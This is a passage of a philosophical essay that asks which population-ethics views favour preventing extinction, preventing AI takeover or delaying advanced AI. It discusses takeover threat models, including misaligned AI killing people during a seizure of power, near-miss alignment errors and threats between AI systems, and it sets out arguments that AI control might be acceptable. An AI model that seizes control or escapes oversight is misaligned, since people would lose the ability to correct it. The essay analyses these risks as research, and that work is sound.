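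The example counts extinction only as the absence of future people. A real catastrophe would also kill people now alive, so preventing it would have the added benefit that Lewis estimated. In Greaves and Ord's example, the present generation sacrifices much more than it gains from the lower risk. This sacrifice is wrong on the hard versions but permissible on the soft versions if future lives would be good on average, because the happiness in those lives can offset the present generation's loss.

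On Thomas's formulas, the narrow, soft version may not require us to prevent extinction even when present people would gain overall. Suppose that survival is worth 10 units to present people, and that the future would contain 1,000 units of negative welfare in bad lives and 100,000 units of positive welfare in good ones. The narrow, soft version first adds the benefit to present people to the harm in the bad lives, which gives −990. The good lives can cancel that reason against survival but can't turn it into a reason in favor, so saving everyone now alive is permissible but not required. On the narrow, hard version, the good lives cancel only the bad lives, and the 10 units remain. We must then prevent extinction, even though this is the version on which future happiness can never justify a sacrifice by the present generation.

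## Is preventing AI takeover good on every view?

A pandemic that killed everyone might leave our part of the universe without a civilisation for a very long time. AI systems that seized control could settle space themselves, whether or not any humans survived. Preventing takeover therefore replaces one large future with another, and its value for each unit of probability moved is

value of the human-led future − value of the AI-run future.

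Preventing AI takeover can be good even on a view where preventing extinction is bad. Someone who values extinction at 0 and expects a human-led future to be worth −20 has a reason to oppose preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone, but should still want to prevent takeover if an AI-run future would be worth −50.

Much of the work on preventing takeover is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment also affects what powerful systems do while humans remain in charge, so it can be good or bad for reasons unrelated to takeover.

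### Would unaligned AI create less value?

In 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that alignment may be roughly neutral on the total view. That view counts a machine's welfare as much as a human's, so alignment has positive value only if aligned systems would lead to more welfare than unaligned ones. Barnett found only weak reasons to expect that.

One possible reason is that unaligned systems might not be conscious. People often picture them as paperclip maximizers without experiences. Barnett replies that aligned and unaligned systems would learn from similar human data and do similar work, so probably both or neither would be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive worm over 530 million years ago. Many theories also tie consciousness to information processing rather than to biology. Even a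 mind that cared only about paperclips might enjoy making them, much as people enjoy owning luxury watches.

Another possible reason is that humans would use aligned AI to create happy minds on purpose. Barnett doubts this because few people are total utilitarians. We breed most farm animals to eat them, and many of us would rather leave nature alone than fill it with computers running happy minds. Barnett expects people to spend their new wealth mostly on themselves and their families. Whether the AI workers producing this wealth were conscious would then depend on which designs were cheapest, as it would after a takeover. Barnett put the chance that alignment work is harmful on the total view at more than 30%.

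A commenter on the essay objected to its focus on by-products of economic activity. A computer designed to produce as much well-being as possible could produce vastly more of it than one that does accounts, so a small group of altruists could matter more than everyone else. If people competing for status owned 90% of resources, they might bid for land on Earth or the finest stars, and the altruists who owned the other 10% could buy most of the computing power cheaply. The commenter guessed that human control would achieve 5–20% of the value of a future run on the commenter's own considered values, and AI control 1–5%. On these guesses, the AI-run future is good, but preventing takeover is still clearly worthwhile.

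Another commenter's simple model has a million possible value systems, of which humans hold a thousand, including yours. An aligned AI that weighs all human values equally gives yours a weight of one in a thousand. If an unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, yours get an expected weight of one in a million. Barnett answered that similar reasoning should make us fear our grandchildren's values, since utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago and could vanish as easily as it appeared. Barnett also thinks creating good experiences is a simple enough goal for many kinds of mind to arrive at.

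The model's thousandfold gap comes from its assumptions, so the dispute is about whether an AI would be likely to arrive at utilitarian values. The commenter suspected that people do so partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pain may have evolved to help with that. AI training mostly relies on a separate process that adjusts the system from outside, which may make pain unnecessary. This is a reason to expect less from AI-run futures, but not a strong one, because nobody knows what makes a system conscious. Barnett's position is also weaker than it may sound, because being unsure which future would be better is compatible with a large expected difference between them.

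Another reply is that preventing takeover keeps options open. If AI systems turn out to deserve control, humans can hand it over later, but they probably can't undo a takeover. Barnett objects that this option is valuable only if humans would use it well. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that we should eventually hand over control, because AI systems could be wiser and more virtuous than people. The proposal first requires strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, that their preferences are stable, and that they have made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company. Even someone who hopes for AI control can therefore want to prevent takeover by untested systems.

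Some critics see the total view's openness to replacing humanity as a reason to reject it. According to *Eigenism* (2026), utilitarians should want to replace us if the resources that support one human could support many contented digital minds. They might do so just by letting economic forces erode human influence. *Eigenism* instead gives most weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to a community, so billions of interchangeable AI systems would add little. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. But a total utilitarian who wants such a cosmos needs AI systems that will reliably create it, and alignment research tries to make systems reliably do what someone wants.

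### Many modest lives or fewer excellent ones

Barnett also suggests that humans prefer small, rich populations, while AI systems might multiply until each had much less. If so, the additive and averaging views can disagree about takeover even when every life is good. In an invented example, a human-led future would contain 100 beings, each with welfare 50, and an AI-run future would contain 1,000 beings, each with welfare 10.

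Total welfare is 5,000 if we prevent takeover and 10,000 if we don't, so preventing it is bad on the total view. On a critical-level view, preventing takeover is good if the critical level is above about 5.6, and if the level is above 10, the AI-run future is worse than an empty one. On the average view, preventing takeover is good if we count only the beings in these two futures, because their average welfare is 50 without takeover and 10 with it. But if more than 800 others have lived with an average welfare of zero, and we count them too, the AI-run future has the higher average and preventing takeover is bad. As with extinction, whether prevention is good on the average view may depend on whether we count past animals.

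### Evidence from current AI systems

Since Barnett wrote, the argument has turned partly to how current AI systems behave. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, January 2025) argues that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward only good behavior and can monitor a model far more closely than a society can monitor its members. Bentham's Bulldog also finds current models nicer than people.

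However, an AI that seizes power is unlikely to be typical, because its takeover would show that some part of its training had failed. Davidson distinguishes training an AI to defer to people from training it to have good values. A takeover would show that the training to defer had failed, but it would be weaker evidence that the training in values had, since an AI could have roughly our values and still refuse to let us decide. Davidson therefore expects an AI that took over to create a good deal of value by human standards.

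Future training may weaken this case. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a computer grades automatically, which rewards completing the task rather than being kind. A system trained mainly this way might care about well-organized code, steady progress and not wasting resources. If it gained control of the future, it could fill most of it with things that have no value to anyone. Bentham's Bulldog adds that current models lack consistent preferences over time, so their good behavior tells us little about what a more coherent successor would want. The evidence counts against the idea that an AI would have random goals, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that AI systems would do better than humans with unchecked power, because nobody has observed a model that has such power and knows it.

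Davidson mainly compares AI takeover with a person or small group using AI to seize power. People who would seize power this way are more likely than average to be ruthless or narcissistic, and some humans are vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI probably wouldn't be. Davidson tentatively concludes that the human takeover would be worse. If so, a project that stops AI systems from taking over only by making them obedient to a would-be dictator could be harmful on the total view.

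### Deaths and losses among people now alive

A presentist judges an AI-run future only by what happens to people alive now. Takeover would not necessarily kill them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives rough estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of living people die in expectation, with a 25% chance that nobody survives.

The largest danger in these estimates is industrial growth. AI systems seeking as many resources as possible might kill everyone as a side effect of boiling the oceans or dismantling the biosphere. Sparing humans would probably delay their expansion by less than a year and reduce the resources they could eventually reach by less than a billionth, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough to prevent this. Such a preference could come from training, or from a trade with other civilisations that care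 about us. Redwood Research puts the chance that AI systems would have this preference at 85%, and the chance that they would have it and it would be enough at about 70%. It might not be enough if several AI systems were racing each other, or if a month's delay mattered greatly to them.

AI systems' slight wish to keep people alive would protect them much less during the takeover itself, when killing people might make success more likely. Killings at that stage account for much of the remaining expected deaths. A smaller part comes from the possibility that AI systems actively want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that the people themselves would regard it as death.

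All these figures are guesses. A commenter put the chance that AI systems would care about us even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the usual result of a takeover. The presentist case for preventing takeover hardly depends on which estimate is right. With about eight billion people alive, making takeover one percentage point less likely saves 40 million of them in expectation if half would die, and 80 million if everyone would. Any survivors of a takeover would also lose their say in the future.

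Barnett agrees that alignment is clearly valuable on this view, and for a further reason. Systems that shared the preferences of people now alive would work to make them healthier and richer, as well as leaving them unharmed. (Delaying AI to gain time for alignment is a harder question, because it also postpones those benefits.)

Under the procreation asymmetry, the welfare of AI minds matters too, but mainly if it is bad. If an AI-run future would contain many miserable minds and a human-led future would contain few, takeover resembles Thomas's drab future, which all four main versions of the asymmetry require us to improve. If the AI-run future would contain no conscious minds, it resembles extinction, and the case for preventing it depends on how it would affect people now alive.

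### Suffering under indifferent systems

An AI-run future without consciousness would be a near-total loss on the total view, but it may be the best kind of takeover on suffering-focused views. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that if AI systems have badly chosen goals, the best we could hope for is that the machinery they spread through space feels nothing.

Lukas Gloor, whose argument about space settlement raised doubts about preventing other kinds of extinction, thinks we can't count on that. Almost any ambitious goal gives a superintelligent system reasons to gather resources and build helpers. If learning and planning well tends to produce minds that can suffer, a system with no concern for suffering would create such minds for even the slightest gain in efficiency. It might also run detailed simulations of evolution, perhaps to estimate how common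 aliens are, and so repeat millions of years of animal suffering many times. Conflict between powerful systems could cause more suffering. Even a 5% credence that digital minds can suffer would make these possibilities important, because so many minds could be involved.

Alignment could prevent most of this suffering. A compassionate system might still need simulations and digital workers, but it would accept fewer or coarser simulations and slightly less efficient workers who were happy most of the time. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Gloor and Kaj Sotala argue that superintelligent AI could help prevent such outcomes as well as cause them. So preventing takeover can be good even on a negative view that opposes preventing a deadly pandemic.

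### How a near miss could be worse than failure

The main argument on the other side is that alignment might almost succeed. An AI aimed at human values has a special interest in minds, unlike one with a goal like making paperclips, so an error in its values could be much worse than unrelated goals would be. Brian Tomasik calls this a near miss in an essay for Reducing Suffering.

The simplest example is a sign error. Suppose a system contains a perfect description of what humans value, but a mistake makes it minimize what they value instead of maximizing it. A more accurate description then leads to a worse outcome. Tomasik compares this with a typing error in the 2016 US presidential election. An aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to tell a colleague that a suspicious email was "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. A typo that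 made the reply meaningless, rather than reversing its meaning, would have done no harm.

A literal sign error should be easy to guard against with repeated checks. Tomasik considers another near miss slightly more realistic, in which people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but it misunderstands what makes a mind happy and creates astronomical numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. These minds would suffer much less intensely than the victims of a sign error, because their suffering would be an accident, but an AI with unrelated goals would have had no reason to create them.

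Near misses are especially troubling for people who want to minimize something that is already rare. Suppose we expect the future to contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Making an AI care about suffering can then prevent at most that millionth. If there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that this concern gets reversed, and the reversed system creates as much suffering as it can, the attempt does more harm than good in expectation. This threshold depends heavily on how much suffering we expect. If we expect the future to contain 1% of the possible suffering, the chance of reversal would have to exceed 1%.

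The same forecast can make alignment research good on the total view and bad on a negative view, because the total view gives much more weight to the happiness that success would create. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an indifferent system creates 10 units of suffering and no happiness, a well-aligned one creates 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and a near miss creates 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness. Alignment research takes one percentage point of probability away from the indifferent system and divides it between the other two. The values in the table are in hundredths of a unit.

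| Share of the point that goes to near misses | Change in suffering | Value on the total view | Absolute negative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −4 | +999 | Good |
| 5% | +41 | +909 | Bad |
| 60% | +590 | −190 | Bad |

The research is bad on the absolute negative view if the share exceeds about 0.9%, and on the total view if it exceeds about 50%. At a share of 5%, the research is good on a weak negative view that gives suffering less than about 23 times the weight of happiness.

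The share need not stay constant as research advances. Near misses would hardly ever happen without alignment research, because nobody would have aimed AI at human values, and they would never happen with perfect alignment. The risk must peak somewhere in between, so whether more research raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak we are on. Current models already work with human concepts and often behave kindly, which suggests that ordinary training has moved us some way from the safe end, where AI has nothing to do with human values, but we can't tell from this whether we have passed the peak. Davidson's hopeful forecast, an AI that takes over with roughly human values, is also more worrying here than on the total view, because such a system could be a near miss.

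Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse than other failures overall. A system that misunderstood happiness might still avoid torture, while an indifferent one would run a simulation full of agony if that was useful. A near miss might also misjudge which systems are conscious and create far fewer minds than a well-aligned AI would. The main reason for special concern about near misses is therefore the risk of sign errors and similar reversals, which could be so much worse than other outcomes that they matter even if very unlikely.

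### Alignment with cruel or careless people

An AI can also do exactly what its controllers want and still cause enormous suffering. Gloor gives the example of a future in which everyone, including a few sadists, gets a vast share of the universe to use as they please. Leaders might follow an ideology of hatred toward some group, and Tomasik points out that many religious people have thought it just for most of humanity to suffer forever.

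People who control AI may be more likely to cause suffering through carelessness than through cruelty. They might give an AI a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds, ask for simulated wilderness without thinking about the animals in it, or fill virtual worlds with characters who can feel pain. An AI with random goals would neglect these beings too. But humans like nature, stories and company, so an AI that serves humans has more reasons to create such beings. If this effect is large enough, even flawless technical alignment could increase suffering.

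Spreading concern for more kinds of beings, the obvious remedy, could also be dangerous if an AI adopted that concern but got it slightly wrong. Tomasik roughly estimates from neuron counts that simulating one human brain would take about as much computing power as simulating 28 cows. If we persuaded people to value happy cows, an AI that misunderstood happiness might fill space with unhappy ones. Someone who thinks a cow matters more than a twenty-eighth as much as a human would find that worse than the same mistake with humans. Tomasik still thinks it is probably good for people who study these problems to care about suffering, but he is less sure that we should try to build that concern into an AI.

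### Gloor's verdict and the precautions behind it

Gloor concluded in 2018 that, on suffering-focused views, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive when researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive when they take care to avoid them. Gloor judged this balance without estimating the probability of a near miss. In the example above, 0.9% is a small enough share that modest changes in research methods could determine whether the work's value is positive or negative.

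The most important precaution is to build systems that people can correct, so that they have time to notice a mistake before it becomes permanent. Another is to avoid giving early systems a complete account of human values. An AI designed to have little effect on the world could first help keep the peace between rival developers, and people could decide later what they ultimately want. Gloor also favors methods in which an AI's choices reflect what a human overseer would approve after long thought, rather than the overseer's immediate reaction.

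These precautions are attractive on the total view too, because a near miss would destroy the happy future that total utilitarians hope for. Gloor expected people with different views to favor much the same research as long as the field wasn't under strong time pressure. AI has advanced so quickly since 2018 that this condition may no longer hold. Under time pressure, a total utilitarian might accept a 5% share of near misses in return for a much better chance of success, but someone who holds the absolute negative view could not.

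Gloor's view is also somewhat at odds with the proposal to hand power to reflective AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog wants developers to give models a virtuous character and a commitment to finding out what is right, instead of just rules to follow. Early systems would then take on more of human morality than Gloor would like, although values that remain open to argument are less dangerous than a fixed specification. Correctable systems have a different weakness because they also obey bad people. The features that let a careful developer repair a near miss would let a cruel one remove an AI's compassion, so protection against both dangers depends on who is allowed to make corrections.

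## Which views favour delaying advanced AI?

Delaying advanced AI would give researchers more time to make it safe, but it would also postpone any good that AI might do. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom weighed these effects under the total view. Each year of delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of possible lives, but these are a tiny fraction of the total because galaxies last for billions of years. Extinction would prevent all future lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, provided that the future would be good.

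If only the welfare of people alive today counts, speed matters far more, because they benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this view implies about AI that far surpasses humans. He sets aside the welfare of people who might never exist, and says that the paper doesn't by itself support any policy. In replies to readers, he added that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

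### Launching now or never

Suppose that people now alive can expect another 40 years of life. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever the risk is below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. The general condition is

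risk < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0),

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve them, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as equal to one today. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of life expectancy count as about 18 and 1,400 years as only about 33, which lowers the limit to about 44%.

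### How long to wait

In practice, we could also launch later, when AI is safer. Bostrom's basic model assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Without discounting, his formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

where r is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 for a reduction of 10% a year. At that rate, we should launch once the risk is down to 18.6%. If it starts at 50%, the first year of waiting removes about five percentage points of risk, while 2.5% of people die, half of whom an immediate launch would have killed anyway. If the risk is 10%, another year removes only one point, and nine-tenths of those who die would have survived the launch.

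In the model, the best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. With an initial risk of 50%, it is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it so little that launching at once is best. Very long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high. At 99%, the best delay is 58 years if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, and it is best never to launch if the risk doesn't fall at all.

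The table shows how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds other considerations, assuming safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
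| Life is twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favors delay here because it shrinks the value of living for centuries. But it can favor speed if life would be much better after the launch, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. The last row assumes that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Even with this assumption, the model favors launching at a risk of about 18% to 21% that everyone dies.

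These delays are probably too short even if only present people count. They assume a constant death rate of 2.5%, which means about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Most people alive are far from old age, so relatively few would die during a short delay. Using 0.8% in the formula raises the best delay in the table's first cell from eight months to about 11 years. At 1%, which allows for people growing older during the delay, it is nearly nine years.

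### Early delays and late pauses

Safety progress may also speed up once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their safety work. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers are five years from that point, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. The yearly rate of reduction then rises to 70% for about four months, falls to 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that, and then stays at 2%.

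If the initial risk is 50%, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years once the system is ready. If we could also shorten the first five years, the best policy in the model would be to skip them entirely and still pause for 1.3 years. Slowing AI research today is therefore harmful in this scenario, while a pause just before launch is valuable. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At an initial risk of 95%, it is no longer best to accelerate at all, and the best pause lasts five years. These results all depend on the assumed burst of safety progress, which is plausible but which no one has measured.

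The best date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Giving priority to the worse off therefore usually favours an earlier launch. It can favour a later one if a full life takes about 70 years and further years add little, because an early launch mainly endangers the young. Bostrom doubts that extra years lose their value this way. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

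### Objections to Bostrom's model

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong questioned its assumption that only AI could greatly extend life. Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. The paper suggests that it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AI if we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He also said he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration.

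The benefits might also go to only a few people. Suppose that a tenth of the population gets 1,400 years and everyone else still gets 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, so launching raises the average if the risk is below 77%. Nine people in ten would bear that risk and gain no extra years. This is a serious problem for anyone who cares about how benefits are shared, and it doesn't show up in the model's main results because they assume everyone gains equally.

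Another commenter pointed out that AI could do worse things than kill people, such as trapping them in permanent servitude. If every failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the 97% limit would fall to 49%. Few failures would be that bad, but those that were would matter on a person-affecting view because the victims would include people alive today.

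Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, called the perspective sociopathic. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that philosophers have long taken the view seriously, and that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than all possible future people. Government budgets may favour current citizens, but few politicians would be indifferent to a painless end of humanity.

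The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives; they also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom answered that love for children favors delay while love for parents favors speed. He left the wish for the world's survival to a separate analysis of existential risk. This reply is incomplete, because a person-affecting view that counts the preferences of people alive today must also count any wish they have for humanity to survive.

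Such a preference needn't be strong to make a large difference. One commenter reran the basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes a related criticism. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life, and argues that developers need the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also calls Bostrom's decision to set future generations aside a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom encourage haste without defending it. Bostrom states the restriction openly, and working out what one moral view implies is normal in philosophy. But in his conclusion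 he calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without repeating that this holds only on the view he examines.

### A delay that changes sign

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) considers humanity's survival instead of individual lifespans. Waiting makes AI safer but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as the extra wait would lower humanity's chance of surviving until launch.

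We can compare this with Bostrom's basic model by applying the same forecast to both. Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year before launch and no chance afterwards.

| Delay | AI risk at launch | Life expectancy of people now alive | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years | 80% |
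| 1 year | 18% | 1,121 years | 82% |
| 10 years | 7% | 1,023 years | 92% |
| 30 years | 0.8% | 677 years | 96% |
| 100 years | Almost 0 | 152 years | 90% |

A ten-year delay is bad for a presentist, because it shortens the average living person's expected life by 97 years, and good on the total view, because it raises humanity's chance of survival by 12 percentage points. On the total view, the best delay is about 29 years, and even a century is better than launching at once. If other dangers had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best delay would be only about eight years. People who hold the total view can therefore disagree about delay because they disagree about the risk from nuclear weapons or pandemics.

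The ten-year delay also resembles the sacrifices that Thomas's theory covers. If it is one of them, the hard versions of the procreation asymmetry presumably forbid it, and the soft versions permit it without requiring it. With a more realistic death rate, the same delay would benefit present people too, and the conflict would arise only for longer delays.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that selfish developers would rationally accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce existential risk. For example, a developer who launches as soon as the risk falls to 18.6% might respond to a safety breakthrough by launching earlier, at the same risk.

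### Economic growth against extinction

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) study a similar choice in which AI mainly makes people richer. They ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity should accept. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year unless AI takes over, in which case it might grow by 30% a year or the AI might kill everyone immediately.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a discount rate of 3%, a planner should accept a risk of up to 45% if the coefficient is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. When the coefficient is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most of the studies they cite support, and conclude that the world invests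 far too little in AI safety.

The very low figures also depend on present lives being close to that ceiling already. The results imply that the model sets present consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence, the level at which it gives life a value of zero. If present consumption were 100 times subsistence instead, the acceptable risk at a coefficient of 1.5 would be about 6%, which is still far below Bostrom's 97% but more than 20 times the published figure.

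Longer lives are another reason for the gap. The economist Charles Jones (2024) found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Extra wealth soon loses its value for people who are already rich, but an extra century of healthy life may not. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) studied economic growth without focusing on AI. According to Bostrom's summary, he argued that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raises risk at first, because richer societies spend more on safety.

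Growiec and Prettner calculate welfare from the average at each moment, so population size doesn't enter the formula directly. They note that the results also apply to total welfare if we subtract the population growth rate from the discount rate. However, their planner chooses between AI now and no AI takeover at all. A total utilitarian might reject a 5% risk today and still want AI in 30 years, so these figures don't measure the value of a temporary delay.

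### Pausing in practice

No government can simply choose when advanced AI is launched, and Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development could move to secret military projects or less careful countries. Computing power could keep growing during the pause and cause a sudden leap in AI when the pause ended. Enforcement might require a totalitarian level of control, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

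The dangers vary with the kind of pause. A leading developer could use up its lead on extra safety work. This requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but the lead may last only a few months. A national moratorium could run longer, but an exemption for the military might concentrate power. An international ban could cover militaries too, but it has a greater risk of becoming permanent. A shorter agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs might avoid some of these problems.

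One commenter objected that many of the items on Bostrom's list describe failed pauses, so they don't count against a successful one. That is correct, but campaigners can't guarantee a successful pause. The expected value of their work includes the chance that they get a bad pause or none at all, as well as any benefits of a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research.

These side effects matter on the total view too. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many interventions can shape the long-term future without changing existential risk, so minimising that risk can lead to harmful decisions. For example, a pause might be harmful if it made extinction less likely but put a military dictatorship in charge of AI.

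### The average view and suffering-focused views

The average view probably favors delay if future people would have better lives than the average person in history. This is an inference from the view itself, since none of these models compares averages across all of history. Present people lose years of life through delay only if the launch eventually succeeds, and they may then be such a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lives that their loss barely changes the average. If the launch fails and nobody lives after them, the delay has given them extra years. The view probably opposes delay if survival would lower the average.

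On suffering-focused views, the value of a delay depends largely on what a failed launch would lead to. Suppose failure would leave machinery that feels nothing, while success would lead to a large civilisation with some suffering. We can again infer that a ten-year delay that makes success more likely increases expected suffering, and so is bad on the absolute negative view. The same delay is good if failure would lead to more suffering than success. A delay also prolongs any present suffering that AI would have ended, such as disease and factory farming, but this matters little if AI could affect suffering on a cosmic scale.

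How long a delay lasts may matter less than the safety work done during it, because that work could make near misses either less or more likely. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter with suffering-focused views argued that humanity's poor handling of its problems makes launching AI even less appealing, although others might see that record as a reason to gamble.

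A permanent ban on advanced AI would be terrible on the total view if AI is necessary for settling space and the future would be good. It would also deprive present people of longer lives. On the absolute negative view, the ban could be good because it might confine suffering to Earth. But enforcing it might require a global dictatorship, which could itself cause great suffering and might eventually build AI for its own purposes.

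## Is work to prevent astronomical suffering good on every view?

Suppose our descendants settle space, and 99% of them have excellent lives while 1% suffer terribly. If the population is large enough, the miserable 1% will far outnumber everyone who has ever lived on Earth. Lukas Gloor uses this case to show that it matters how we prevent such suffering. Almost everyone would want to fix whatever makes the 1% miserable, but very few would want to do it by making sure that none of these people, happy or unhappy, ever exist.

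A small version of the case, with invented numbers, shows how much these two solutions differ. In it, the future contains 100 people. Ninety-nine have a welfare of 10 and never suffer, and one has a welfare of −50 and is never happy. The table gives the value of three ways to remove the suffering.

| View | Give the miserable person a life at 10 | Never create that person | Prevent the whole future |
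|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +60 | +50 | −940 |
| Critical-level, with the level at 5 | +60 | +55 | −440 |
| Weak negative, suffering counts 10 times as much | +510 | +500 | −490 |
| Weak negative, suffering counts 30 times as much | +1,510 | +1,500 | +510 |
| Absolute negative | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| Procreation asymmetry | Good | Good | Disputed |
| Presentist | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the absolute negative view, all three are equally good, because each removes 50 units of suffering and nothing else counts. On the total view, preventing the whole future is nearly 16 times as bad as helping the miserable person is good. The disputed entry reflects the disagreement between Holtug and Mogensen over whether a few miserable lives make survival bad.

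On the average view, either of the first two changes raises the average welfare of these lives from 9.4 to 10. Preventing the whole future is good only if everyone else who ever lives has an average welfare above 9.4. The agreement about the middle column has one exception, which is that leaving out the miserable person would lower the average if everyone except that person averaged below −50. Improving that person's life would still be good.

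The presentist values are zero on the assumption that nobody alive today will live to see this future. They become slightly negative if the work uses money that could have helped people alive today.

Even on the total view, s-risk work is rarely the top priority. In the example, helping the miserable person is worth 60, while saving the whole future from extinction is worth 940. But preventing a future filled mostly with misery, worth −940, is as valuable as securing a future worth +940. How much a total utilitarian should spend on s-risks therefore depends largely on how likely such miserable futures are.

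People who care only about suffering also have a reason to prefer the targeted methods. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that humanity's survival could vastly increase or reduce suffering, because we might cause suffering ourselves but might also relieve suffering caused by alien civilisations. It tentatively concludes that improving the quality of our future is the safest aim for a wide range of impartial values.

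### Conflict and threats between AI systems

Two AI systems might each bind themselves to demand 60% of some resource before seeing what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, so the systems fight. If one has threatened to torture minds that the other cares about, it may now carry out the threat.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) sets out how the Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to make such failures less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two systems could agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. A system could also adopt a surrogate goal, which is a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one. If the new goal is to prevent the production of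 some worthless object, a rival would do better to threaten to make the objects than to threaten torture, and nobody would suffer if the rival carried out the threat.

Both methods leave each side's demands unchanged. They make real wars and torture less likely, and make it more likely that the same agents do about as well against each other with less destruction. This is good on the total view because wars destroy happy lives and the resources that could support more of them.

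But an agreement may benefit all the agents that bargain without benefiting others it affects. Two systems that avoid a war may both go on exploiting digital workers, and peace leaves more workers to exploit. On the absolute negative view, a war that destroyed both systems could sometimes be better than an agreement. A simulated war could also cause suffering if it included conscious soldiers. These problems are much smaller for surrogate goals, which specifically target threats to cause suffering.

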